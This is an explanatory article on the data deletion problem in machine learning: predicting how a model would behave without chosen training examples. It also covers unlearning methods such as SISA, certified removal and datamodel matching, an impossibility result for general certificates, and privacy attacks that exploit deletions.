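# The data deletion problem in machine learning: predicting how a model would behave without part of its training data

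## What the data deletion problem asks

The data deletion problem is to predict how a trained model would behave if its developers had left out a chosen part of the training data. The prediction has to be fast, because developers can always find the answer slowly by retraining the model without that data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses the name in this sense and defines the problem precisely enough to prove things about it.

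Statisticians have studied a small version of this question for decades. In 1982, Cook and Weisberg wrote about "case deletion diagnostics", which measure how a fitted model changes when one observation is removed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, describes this leave-one-out effect as the oldest measure of a training example's influence. Recent papers also use the terms datamodeling and predictive data attribution for much the same question.

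### Training, and why inspecting the data is not enough

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A photo classifier turns pixels into a label, and a language model turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the parameters using examples, such as labelled photos or passages of text. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how poor the model's current output is. A language model's loss on a sentence is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats with the next example or batch.

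In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 100,000 training steps. To find out by brute force how that model would have behaved without about a hundred of its training documents, one would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

Reading the hundred documents is not enough to predict the effect of removing them. Each gradient step starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so removing an example from step 500 changes the starting point of every later step. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that the change in the final loss therefore differs from the example's contribution when it was used. The same paper notes that examples of class B can help a model recognise class A by providing a contrast, so the data that matter for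 an output need not resemble it.

Removing an example can also have little effect if similar examples remain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photos, and again tested how well an outsider could tell from a model's behaviour that a given image was in its training set. Some of the remaining images became much easier to detect, because their duplicates had masked their contribution. The researchers also present evidence that removing the most extreme outliers turns formerly ordinary examples into outliers. Data near the end of training also seem to have more influence. Bordt and Pawelczyk marked some training text with a faint noise pattern and detected the later marks more reliably. A document's text doesn't show its position in training or how it relates to the other data.

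### Precomputation, prediction and the response function

Gunn splits the work between two algorithms. Precomputation is slow and runs once, alongside training. It receives a description of the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, meaning the whole training procedure, together with the training dataset $T$, and it outputs the trained model $\mathcal{A}(T)$ plus whatever auxiliary information will be useful later. It may use resources comparable to those of training itself. Prediction is fast and runs once per question. It receives a deletion set $D$, which contains the examples whose absence is in question, and a measurement $\phi$, which can be any single number that one can read off a trained model, such as its loss on one sentence. It must return an estimate of

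$$\phi(\mathcal{A}(T \setminus D))$$

in far less time than retraining would take, and ideally in a time that does not grow with the number $n$ of training examples. Precomputation runs before anyone has chosen $D$ or $\phi$, so the stored information has to serve questions that nobody has thought of yet.

An example is either in the training set or out of it, which leaves no room for calculus. Gunn therefore gives each example $i$ a downweight $w_i$, which is 0 if training uses the example in full and 1 if training ignores it. In the simplest case, gradient descent on one example at a time, the run starts from fixed initial parameters $\theta_0$ and at example $i$ performs the step

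$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - (1 - w_i)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_{i-1}).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, scaled by the step size. At $w_i = 0$, this is ordinary gradient descent. At $w_i = 1$, training skips example $i$ and leaves the parameters unchanged. Values in between shorten the step. They don't correspond to any real dataset, but they connect the two cases by a continuous path along which we can take derivatives.

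The response function $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$ gives the measurement $\phi$ of the model trained with downweights $w$. The list of downweights $\mathbf{1}_D$ has a 1 at every member of $D$ and a 0 everywhere else, so $f(\mathbf{0})$ is the measurement on the existing model and $f(\mathbf{1}_D)$ is the number to predict. A scheme has error $\varepsilon$ on a given $D$ and $\phi$ if its prediction lies within $\varepsilon$ of $f(\mathbf{1}_D)$.

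In Gunn's test case, $\mathcal{A}$ trains microgpt, a miniature language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names. The deletion set is the 18 names that contain the letter "x", and the measurement is the loss on the name "max". The question is how much worse the model would predict "max" if it had been trained without those 18 names.

Practical training runs use batches, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the step in a form that covers them. They use the opposite convention, an importance weight of 1 for an example in full use and 0 for an absent one, which equals $1 - w_i$. With downweights, their step for plain gradient descent reads

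$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} (1 - w_i)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, also keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. The downweights enter these averages through the gradient, so the definition of $f$ stays the same.

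### A model with three training examples

The smallest useful instance has the numbers 1, 2 and 9 as its training set. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, the learning algorithm picks the $\theta$ with the smallest sum of squared distances to the training numbers, and the measurement is $\theta$ itself. That minimizer is the mean, so the model outputs 4. Without the 9 it would output 1.5. With downweight $w$ on the 9, the learning algorithm minimizes

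$$(\theta - 1)^2 + (\theta - 2)^2 + (1 - w)(\theta - 9)^2,$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

$$f(w) = \frac{1 + 2 + 9(1 - w)}{2 + (1 - w)} = \frac{12 - 9w}{3 - w}.$$

The formula gives $f(0) = 4$ and $f(1) = 1.5$, as it should, and $f(0.5) = 3$ at the halfway point. The first half of the deletion thus lowers the output by 1 and the second half lowers it by 1.5, so $f$ is a curve even for a model this simple. Although the curve is easy to write down for a mean of three numbers, no such formula is known for a neural network, where each exact value of $f$ requires a training run.

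### The artist's question

Gunn illustrates the use of such predictions with an artist whose work is in the training data of a new model. The model later produces an image that looks related to that work. The resemblance may come from the artist's work or from a style shared by thousands of other pictures in the data. To find out, one searches the training data for the artist's work, calls the results $D$, and lets the measurement $\phi$ be the probability that the model produces this image. If the predicted probability falls sharply when $D$ is removed, the image depended on the artist's work. If it barely changes, the model would have been about as likely to produce the image without the artist's work. People can use this prediction as a starting point in disputes over copyright and credit, but it does not settle them.

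Predicting a model's behavior without some of its training data is useful in interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do, because explaining an output by its training data involves a claim about what would have happened without that data. For privacy, the difference between a model trained with a person's records and one trained without them indicates how much the model can reveal about that person. The science of learning relies on controlled experiments on training data, which usually require one training run each. This is so expensive that Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in a single run.

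### Settling what is to be deleted and what takes its place

To delete "the artist's work", someone must first decide which training examples it includes, and that choice can greatly change the result. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce word for word when given the first half. They then removed every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the removed passages verbatim. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the filter, and other passages followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers used stricter filters that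 also caught partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The 40% figure was correct for the first deletion set, but that set was narrower than most people would mean by "without these passages".

Copies have the same effect on the three-number model. If we add a second 9, the mean of 1, 2, 9 and 9 is 5.25. Deleting one 9 lowers the output by 1.25, to 4. Deleting both lowers it by 3.75, to 1.5, which is three times the effect of deleting one. Removing the copies one at a time would therefore make each look rather unimportant. So in the artist's case, $D$ should at least contain the reposts, crops and thumbnails. Whether it should also contain written descriptions of the pictures, or imitations by other people, depends on what the person asking wants to know.

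Deleting a record from a raw collection can add another to the training set if developers filter the collection before training, for example by removing near-duplicates. Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, study a rule under which a record blocks any later record that is similar enough, even if the earlier record is itself blocked. For example, if records a, b and c appear in that order, and b resembles both a and c but a and c are unlike, the rule keeps only a. Deleting b and applying the rule again lets c into the training set, so deleting a record the model never trained on changes the model. With $\mathcal{C}$ as the selection rule and $T$ as the raw collection, $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{C}(T \setminus D))$ and $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{C}(T) \setminus D)$ are different models in this case. Jayraj and colleagues tried 51 similarity cutoffs on 1,001 records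 from the question-and-answer site AskUbuntu, and at 13 of them, deleting an initially excluded record let another one in. Downweighting records in the loss happens after selection, so it corresponds to the second formula.

The measurement can also be ambiguous. "Would the model have produced this image?" may refer to the probability of exactly this image or of anything equally close to the artist's style, and one deletion can affect the two quite differently. Liu and colleagues count a passage as completed when the model's most probable continuation matches it token for token, but they also define looser versions that ignore capital letters or tolerate a few edits. A yes-or-no test like this can also give the same result when the underlying probabilities have shifted a good deal, whereas a loss would reflect that shift.

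Deleting examples also leaves gaps in the training batches, which can be handled in several ways. If one example in a batch of eight has downweight 1, seven gradients remain in the sum. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) still divide by the original batch size, which makes the step somewhat weaker. Alternatives are to divide by seven or to fill the empty place with another example. Bordt and Pawelczyk made the reverse replacement, putting experimental text in place of 3.7 billion tokens of ordinary training text (1.8% of the total), so comparing their model with the unmodified one measures the effect of a swap. In the three-number model, replacing the 9 with a second 2 gives 5/3, or about 1.67, while plain deletion gives 1.5. With Adam, a step with a zero gradient still moves the parameters because the update uses an average of earlier gradients.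 Gunn requires only that a model trained with $w_i = 1$ contain no information about example $i$. Several conventions meet that requirement but produce different models.

The problem is harder when a model generates part of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a learner acts and trains on the results. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives the example of a learner that chooses an action in round 1, updates on the reward, and chooses again in round 2. After removing the round 1 update, one can either replay the recorded second round to the altered learner or let it choose again, perhaps differently, and collect a new second round. Rege constructs a case in which the effect of the removal has opposite signs under the two procedures, and proves that in general even knowing all the replay effects does not determine the effect with newly collected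 data. For a fixed training set, which is Gunn's setting, the two procedures are the same.

### This model, or the average model

A model's initial parameters are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. The question about $D$ can therefore mean either how this particular model would have turned out with the same random choices but without $D$, or how a fresh run without $D$ would turn out on average.

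Ilyas and Engstrom show what this does to accuracy. Let $\hat f(w)$ be the prediction, and take averages $\mathbb{E}$ over the randomness of training. Adding and subtracting the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[f(w)]$ inside the square splits the expected squared error in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

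The cross term drops out because $\hat f(w)$ does not vary with the run and the deviations of $f(w)$ from its average cancel. The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. A better method can shrink it. The second is the irreducible error, which is the variance of the outcome and is the same for every method. Suppose three equally likely runs without $D$ would give losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The best possible prediction is 1.2, which still has an expected squared error of about 0.027. A prediction of 1.5 would add 0.09 of reducible error.

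Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by making the random choices part of $\mathcal{A}$. With the initial parameters, the data order and all other randomness fixed, $f(w)$ has one value for each $w$, so its variance is zero and any remaining error comes from the prediction method. They call this task single-model data attribution, and Gunn adopts it. The weighted gradient step suits it well because a deleted example keeps its place in the order, so every other example is still used at the same step.

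Predicting a single model's behavior is harder than predicting the average over random seeds, because averaging a perfect single-model predictor's results over many seeds also gives the average, while a perfect predictor of the average can still be wrong about every individual model. Fixing the randomness does not make $f$ a simple function of $w$, however. Ilyas and Engstrom note that under many standard training routines, a slight change in $w$ can change the gradient of $f$ wildly.

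The appropriate reading depends on who is asking. The artist's complaint about an image that one particular model produced calls for the single-model answer. A company deciding whether to license the same pictures for its next model has no particular training run in mind, so it needs the average over runs. The two answers can differ because even the true effect of leaving an example out varies with the initial parameters and the composition of the batches, as *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found. A finding about one seed may therefore not hold for another. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that deviations from the average are correlated across measurements because they all come from one training run, so taking many measurements on the same retrained model is a poor way to average out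 the randomness.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for predicting the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. In a small regression task, they found the training point whose removal shifted the average output the most, but removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly and made the outputs vary far more between runs. A ranking based only on averages would treat the second point as fairly unimportant, even though removing it makes the result of any single run much less certain.

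### The other meaning of "data deletion"

In law and in much of computer science, "data deletion" instead means removing a person's data from a system already in use. *Making AI forget you* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase this way and shows a notice from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Privacy laws in California and Virginia contain rules on such requests. *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* raises the question of what removal should mean once the data have trained a model. The strictest answer is to obtain the same model as if it had never seen the data, which Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, reports under the name "exact deletion". *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) likewise evaluates deletion from networks of AI agents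 against an ideal counterfactual network.

Both senses therefore refer to the same model, $\mathcal{A}(T \setminus D)$. A deletion request requires replacing the model in use with that model or a close imitation, and producing the imitation is called unlearning. In Gunn's problem, the goal is to predict a number about that model without having to build it. A good solution could help with unlearning, but Gunn cautions that it would not fully solve unlearning, and that applying it naively can in some cases harm the privacy it is meant to protect.

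## Choosing between predicting, retraining and unlearning

Prediction gives the developer a numerical estimate of how the model $\mathcal{A}(T \setminus D)$ would behave, retraining gives that model itself, and unlearning gives an altered copy of the model already in use.

| | Prediction | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one number | a new model | the old model, altered |
| Inputs | stored precomputation, $D$, measurement $\phi$ | learning algorithm, remaining data | old model, $D$, usually some remaining data |
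| Cost per request | ideally close to running the model | a full training run | anything up to a full training run |
| Guarantee | an error bound, for some methods | correct by definition | exact, statistical or none, depending on the method |
| Typical use | explaining outputs, comparing many deletion sets | checking predictions, replacing a model | answering deletion requests |

A prediction is enough for an artist who wants to know whether a generated picture depended on their work. When a patient withdraws from a medical study, the model itself has to change, because a prediction leaves the old one in use. Someone comparing a thousand candidate deletion sets can predict the effect of each and retrain only for the few that matter, since retraining a thousand times is rarely practical. If the model is small or requests are rare, retraining is the obvious choice for all of these purposes.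 Unlearning becomes attractive when training is expensive and requests keep coming.

### Exact unlearning by limiting what each example can reach

Ginart and colleagues define exact deletion in terms of probability distributions. For a single record $i$ and a deletion operation $R$, they require

$$R(T, \mathcal{A}(T), i) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(T \setminus \{i\}),$$

where the sign in the middle means equality in distribution over the randomness of training.

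Nobody can verify a deletion by inspecting the model's parameters, because the definition concerns distributions. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that training runs on different data can end with the same parameters. The evidence of deletion therefore has to be the procedure that produced the model.

Retraining always meets the definition, so the only difficulty is speed. There is a limit to how much time a faster method can save, because a learning algorithm has to read each of the $n$ training examples at least once. If $m$ deletion requests follow, that first pass alone takes on the order of $n/m$ time per request.

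The method of Bourtoule and colleagues is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It restructures training in advance so that each example can affect only a small part of the result:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no gradients or other information.
2. Within each shard, the developer divides the data into $R$ slices. Training begins on slice 1, continues on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on until it covers the whole shard. Before adding each slice, the developer saves the parameters.
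3. To answer a query, every model gives a label and the majority wins. The voting rule must not depend on training data, or it would need unlearning too.
4. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold the example, loads the parameters saved before that slice, and trains from there without the example. All the other models stay as they are.

One request therefore requires retraining on at most one shard, which takes about $1/S$ of the computation of retraining on everything. Slicing reduces this by up to a further factor of $(R+1)/2$, but only if the example is in the last slice. For an example in a random slice, retraining takes on average $(2R+1)/(3R)$ of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard, or about two thirds when $R = 50$.

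The savings shrink as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests fall in different shards. Eight random requests in one batch affect about 6.7 of 20 shards on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photos of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. Sharding stopped helping once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

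On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the results were much worse. The speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Each model had seen too few examples of each class, and voting did not make up for it. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but the developer must be sure that nobody will ask to delete any of that data.

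In SISA, the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole sharded procedure, so exact deletion means matching a sharded ensemble trained without $D$. This doesn't show how the single large model that the developer might otherwise have trained would behave without $D$. Random sharding saves little retraining if $D$ is a whole category, since nearly every shard will contain some of it. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) addresses this case with a series of modified SISA designs.

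Exact deletion can take far less computation for simpler learning algorithms. Ginart and colleagues studied k-means clustering, where the model is a set of $k$ centres placed among the data points. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

Their quantized version rounds the centres to a randomly shifted grid in every iteration and saves the intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm checks whether any rounded centre would have been different without the point. If not, the centres already match the retrained ones and only the saved records need updating. If so, or if the point served as a starting centre, the algorithm retrains from scratch.

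A cluster of 1,000 numbers with mean 4 shows why retraining is rarely necessary. Deleting a 9 moves the mean by about 0.005. If the mean is rounded to a randomly shifted grid with a spacing of 0.1, this changes the rounded value about 5% of the time. A finer grid gives more accurate centres but makes retraining more frequent.

Their other version is closer to SISA. It divides the points among buckets, clusters each bucket separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a point requires redoing only the clustering of its bucket and the final step.

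Ginart and colleagues trained each version once on six datasets and then deleted 1,000 random points one at a time. The quantized version was 2.2 to 584 times faster than retraining after every deletion, and the bucket version was 13 to 71 times faster. The quantized version's speedup was smallest on handwritten digits, which have 784 dimensions, and largest on a dataset with a million records and 115 dimensions. Cluster quality mostly stayed within a few percent of ordinary k-means, although the bucket version's loss was 44% higher on a small dataset of cell types. Neither algorithm can be applied directly to neural networks, whose parameters are not averages of data points.

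### Certified removal for linear models

Certified removal is less strict than exact unlearning. It allows some influence of the deleted data to remain, provided that noise hides it. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the usual definition. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearned model. For every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in O] \le e^{c}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(T \setminus D) \in O] + \delta,$$

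and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If $c = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer who sees the model can conclude very little about whether $D$ was ever in it.

The definition of unlearning resembles differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. But differential privacy leaves every record with a small influence, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that reducing this influence to zero for all records would make learning impossible. Unlearning has to remove the influence of particular records while the model keeps learning from the others.

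*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein et al., 2020) gives a method for certified removal from linear models, which base their output on a weighted sum of the input features. The method starts from the existing parameters and takes one Newton step on the loss of the remaining data. This step uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the current point to move to where the minimum would be if the loss were a parabola.

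In the three-number model, the loss that remains after deleting the 9 is $(\theta - 1)^2 + (\theta - 2)^2$. At the current value $\theta = 4$, its slope is 10 and its second derivative is 4. The Newton step moves $\theta$ down by $10/4 = 2.5$, to 1.5, which is exactly the retrained answer because this loss is a parabola. In logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, the loss is not a parabola, so the result differs slightly from the retrained answer. Random noise added in training masks the difference. These errors accumulate with each removal, so noise of a given size can mask the error from only a limited number of removals.

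Bourtoule and colleagues object that this guarantee is probabilistic and hard to extend to neural networks. Guo and colleagues handle non-linear models by putting a linear model on top of a network that computes its features. That network must have been trained either on public data, which the guarantee does not cover, or with differential privacy.

### Altering a finished model

Most unlearning methods for neural networks are post hoc, meaning that they change a finished model without regard to how the developer trained it. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on $D$. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the remaining data so that the model stays useful.

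Gunn observes that an unlearning method such as gradient ascent can be applied to data the model never trained on. The model should stay the same in that case, but gradient ascent would still raise its loss on that data.

The same flaw affects data that the model did train on. The loss on a deleted example should rise only to the level it would have in a model retrained without it, and the developer does not know that level. If close relatives of the example remain in the training set, its loss may barely need to rise. The loss should also rise on remaining examples if the model's predictions for them depended on the deleted ones. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. They ran SCRUB, then one of the strongest post hoc unlearning methods, on CIFAR-10 and tracked individual images. Different images reached the right level at different times and then overshot it, so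 no single stopping time worked for all of them.

Evaluations can miss such failures. In a test called U-LiRA, an adversary sees the unlearned model's output on an image and guesses whether the image came from the deleted set or was never used in training. The unlearning method passes if the adversary can't tell. But a method that damages the model so badly that it answers at random also passes, because the model then treats both kinds of image alike.

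Georgiev and colleagues therefore compared unlearned models directly with retrained ones. For each image, they measured how strongly 100 unlearned and 100 retrained classifiers favoured the correct label, then computed the KL divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero when they match. On this measure, earlier gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The experiments used small image classifiers in 2024, so they don't show how post hoc methods perform on today's language models, but they do show that a rising loss on the deleted data is poor evidence of unlearning.

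### Why no certificate can cover every learning algorithm

In 2026, Gunn left open whether post hoc methods work in practice and asked what anyone could prove about them. Proposition 5 of that paper shows that an unlearning method can have a certificate valid for every learning algorithm only if it makes no real use of the trained model.

The argument begins with a definition. An unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ receives the trained model $\mathcal{A}(T)$, the full dataset $T$ and the deletion set $D$. It is certified for $\mathcal{A}$ if there is some algorithm $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ such that, for every $T$ and $D$,

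$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(T), T, D) \approx \bar{\mathcal{A}}(T \setminus D).$$

The algorithm on the right is run without $D$, so the output on the left can reveal almost nothing about $D$. The sign $\approx$ can stand for any standard of indistinguishability, including the inequality used for certified removal. $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ need not be $\mathcal{A}$ or produce a useful model, so a method that always returns a blank model meets this definition perfectly.

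Now suppose that $\mathcal{U}$ is certified for every learning algorithm at once. For any learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and any example $x_*$ that is not in $T$, we can construct a learning algorithm $\mathcal{B}$ that returns a blank model, written $\bot$, if $x_*$ is in its training data and otherwise runs $\mathcal{A}$. Nobody would use $\mathcal{B}$ in practice, but it is still a learning algorithm, so the certificate covers it and there is a matching $\bar{\mathcal{B}}$.

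If $\mathcal{B}$ trains on $T$, which lacks $x_*$, it produces $\mathcal{A}(T)$. Deleting $D$ then gives

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(T), T, D) \approx \bar{\mathcal{B}}(T \setminus D).$$

If $\mathcal{B}$ instead trains on $T$ with $x_*$ added, it produces a blank model. Deleting both $D$ and $x_*$ leaves the same remaining data as before, so

$$\mathcal{U}(\bot, T \cup \{x_*\}, D \cup \{x_*\}) \approx \bar{\mathcal{B}}(T \setminus D).$$

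Both outputs are close to the same thing and therefore close to each other:

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(T), T, D) \approx_2 \mathcal{U}(\bot, T \cup \{x_*\}, D \cup \{x_*\}).$$

The subscript 2 indicates that the errors of two comparisons add up. The method $\mathcal{U}$ receives the trained model on the left and a blank one on the right, but the results are practically indistinguishable. Any useful model that $\mathcal{U}$ returns must therefore be one it could have built from the dataset alone, which amounts to retraining.

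The argument would not apply to a certificate limited to realistic training procedures, since $\mathcal{B}$ is arguably contrived and could be excluded. The proof of such a certificate would have to use some fact about how the model was trained, as Gunn concludes it must. The proofs for k-means and linear models do this, so the proposition does not rule out their certificates. It also does not apply to methods that rely on experiments and claim no certificate.

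Some published security proofs make no reference to the learning algorithm. Gunn explains that they avoid contradiction because they do not guarantee that the resulting model is correct, and that where they apply, the methods are essentially retraining. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore check how accurate the model is under the same settings, and whether retraining would have taken any more computation.

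### Turning predictions into an unlearned model

A good enough predictor of leave-out outputs supplies the missing targets. Georgiev and colleagues built an unlearning method called datamodel matching on this idea. They began with an impractical version that assumed the developer already knew what the retrained model would output. They briefly continued training the existing model on all of $D$ and a sample of the remaining data, using the retrained model's outputs as targets instead of the original labels and minimizing the squared difference from them. Once the model's output on an example reached its target, it generally stayed there, so the exact stopping time mattered little.

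This idealized version, called oracle matching, came close to the retrained models using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Training from scratch without $D$ needed more than 60% of a full run to do equally well on the deleted examples. The 5% excludes the compute needed to obtain the targets, which here came from retrained models.

Datamodel matching replaces the true outputs with predictions. Given a predictor that assigns each training example $i$ a contribution $\beta_i(x)$ to the model's output on input $x$, the target is

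$$h(x) = \phi_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in D} \beta_i(x),$$

where $\phi_x(\theta)$ is the existing model's output on $x$. If that output is 5.0 and the deleted examples contributed 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the target is 4.2. Every input in the sample needs its own list of contributions, which would be costly for a whole dataset, but a sample of about 4% of the training data was enough.

The tests used nine deletion sets of 10 to 500 images from CIFAR-10 and three sets of 200 or 500 images from part of ImageNet. Some sets were random, and others were coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way, which are closer to real deletion requests. Datamodel matching did nearly as well as the idealized version, beat all the gradient-based methods tested, and preserved accuracy. It was weakest on a minority of the remaining examples, possibly because the extra training undid some of the model's original overfitting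 to them.

To work well for coherent groups, the predictions had to include each example's effect on the model's output for other examples. When Georgiev and colleagues kept only each deleted image's effect on the output for that same image, the results were just as good for random sets but worse for coherent groups. Training on one image also helps the model with similar images, and the simplified predictor ignored this.

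The main weakness is the compute needed to build the predictor. Georgiev and colleagues fitted theirs to 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data, and left this out of the compute they reported because it is done only once. If training on half the data takes half the compute, this equals about 10,000 full training runs. Even if each deletion then takes only 5% of a run, a developer would have to answer more than 10,000 separate requests before the method used less compute than retraining for each one. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the threshold to a little over 500 requests. A predictor called TRAK, which needed about a thousandth of the compute, gave worse results but still beat the earlier methods.

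Even 500 requests may be too many for one predictor. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, and they expect that after many updates the model could drift so far from the original that the predictor needs recalibrating. They also expect the method to need a lot of computation for tasks with many possible outputs, such as language modelling, because it would have to predict every output separately.

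They also studied a linear model in which ordinary training on the remaining data is certain to reach the right answer eventually. The model had 400 parameters, and they deleted 5 of its 100 training points. Less than 0.01% of the required change (measured by squared length) lay in directions that the remaining points covered, so ordinary training approached the answer slowly. Adding gradient ascent on the deleted points gave a fast start, but the model then overshot and diverged. Matching the correct outputs on all 100 points converged faster than ordinary training. But with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, ordinary training with full batches was slightly faster.

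### A prediction leaves the data in place

The target formula could also serve as an unlearning method by itself, with the developer keeping the old model and correcting each output before anyone sees it. Georgiev and colleagues tested this, and the corrected outputs closely matched those of retrained models. They still give reasons for changing the parameters. Privacy may require deleting the original model, every new input would need its own predictor, and a developer may want to give the model to someone else.

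The privacy objection applies to any data deletion scheme in Gunn's sense, as one can infer from the definition. Precomputation runs before anyone has chosen $D$, so the trained model and the stored information depend on examples that someone may later want deleted. A correct prediction for $D$ changes neither. Anyone who holds the stored information can still request a prediction for an empty deletion set to get the original model's behavior, or compare that with the prediction for $D$ to see what $D$ contributed.

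To erase the data, the developer would also have to replace or discard the precomputation. The definition used by Ginart and colleagues requires this, because they count any saved records as part of the model. So their quantized k-means updates its records even when the centres stay the same. With SISA, the developer would have to replace or discard all parameters saved after the deleted example entered training, because they depend on it.

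### When a deletion exposes data

Even perfect retraining can reveal information to someone who sees the model both before and after. If a service publishes the exact sum of its users' numbers, the drop after one user leaves is that user's number. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on classifiers that compares a model's outputs on a record before and after a deletion to infer whether that record was the deleted one. In several settings, this revealed more about who had been in the training data than attacking the original model alone, so a deletion request can make the person who files it easier to identify.

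Deleting one person's data can also expose people who did not ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median, taken as the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. If three people's values are 1, 2 and 9, the published median is 2. When the person with the 9 withdraws, the median becomes 1, which reveals another person's value.

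Cohen and colleagues construct a task that can be solved with differential privacy on a fixed dataset but becomes unsafe once deletions are possible. The leak therefore can't be blamed on the task alone, as it could be with an exact median, which reveals somebody's number even before any deletion. An attacker who controls a few of the records can delete them one at a time, look at the retrained answer after each deletion, and reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

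A simpler attack in the same paper shows the mechanism, though it needs far more records. The attacker wants to learn which of the numbers from 1 to $n$ belong to a hidden group. The dataset contains one copy of each hidden number, plus many copies of every number that belong to the attacker. The attacker's copies of each number total a multiple of three. The published statistic is how many numbers have a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, which is zero at the start. The attacker then picks some numbers and deletes two copies of each. If the attacker had 30 copies of the number 5, its count falls to 28, or to 29 if 5 is in the hidden group. Only 29 leaves remainder 2, so the new statistic equals the number of hidden members among the attacker's picks. Deleting one more copy of each pick restores the original remainders, so the attacker can repeat the process with different picks.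 Enough rounds reveal the whole group unless the published statistics are very inaccurate.

This task is artificial, and the attack needs a new answer after every batch of deletions. But the attack shows that any definition of unlearning that allows perfect retraining also allows this leak. Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, under which an attacker may learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the initial output and the deleted values already reveal. Publishing exact sums meets this standard, because an attacker can already calculate the new sum by subtracting the deleted values from the old one.

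Similar harm can arise in a less contrived way from what Carlini and colleagues call the privacy onion effect, in which removing the examples most exposed to privacy attacks exposes others. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to request deletion, each round of requests may expose new people. A developer can identify them by predicting or retraining, but most developers have no routine reason to check.

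### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. These include that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists, and that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it of the request.

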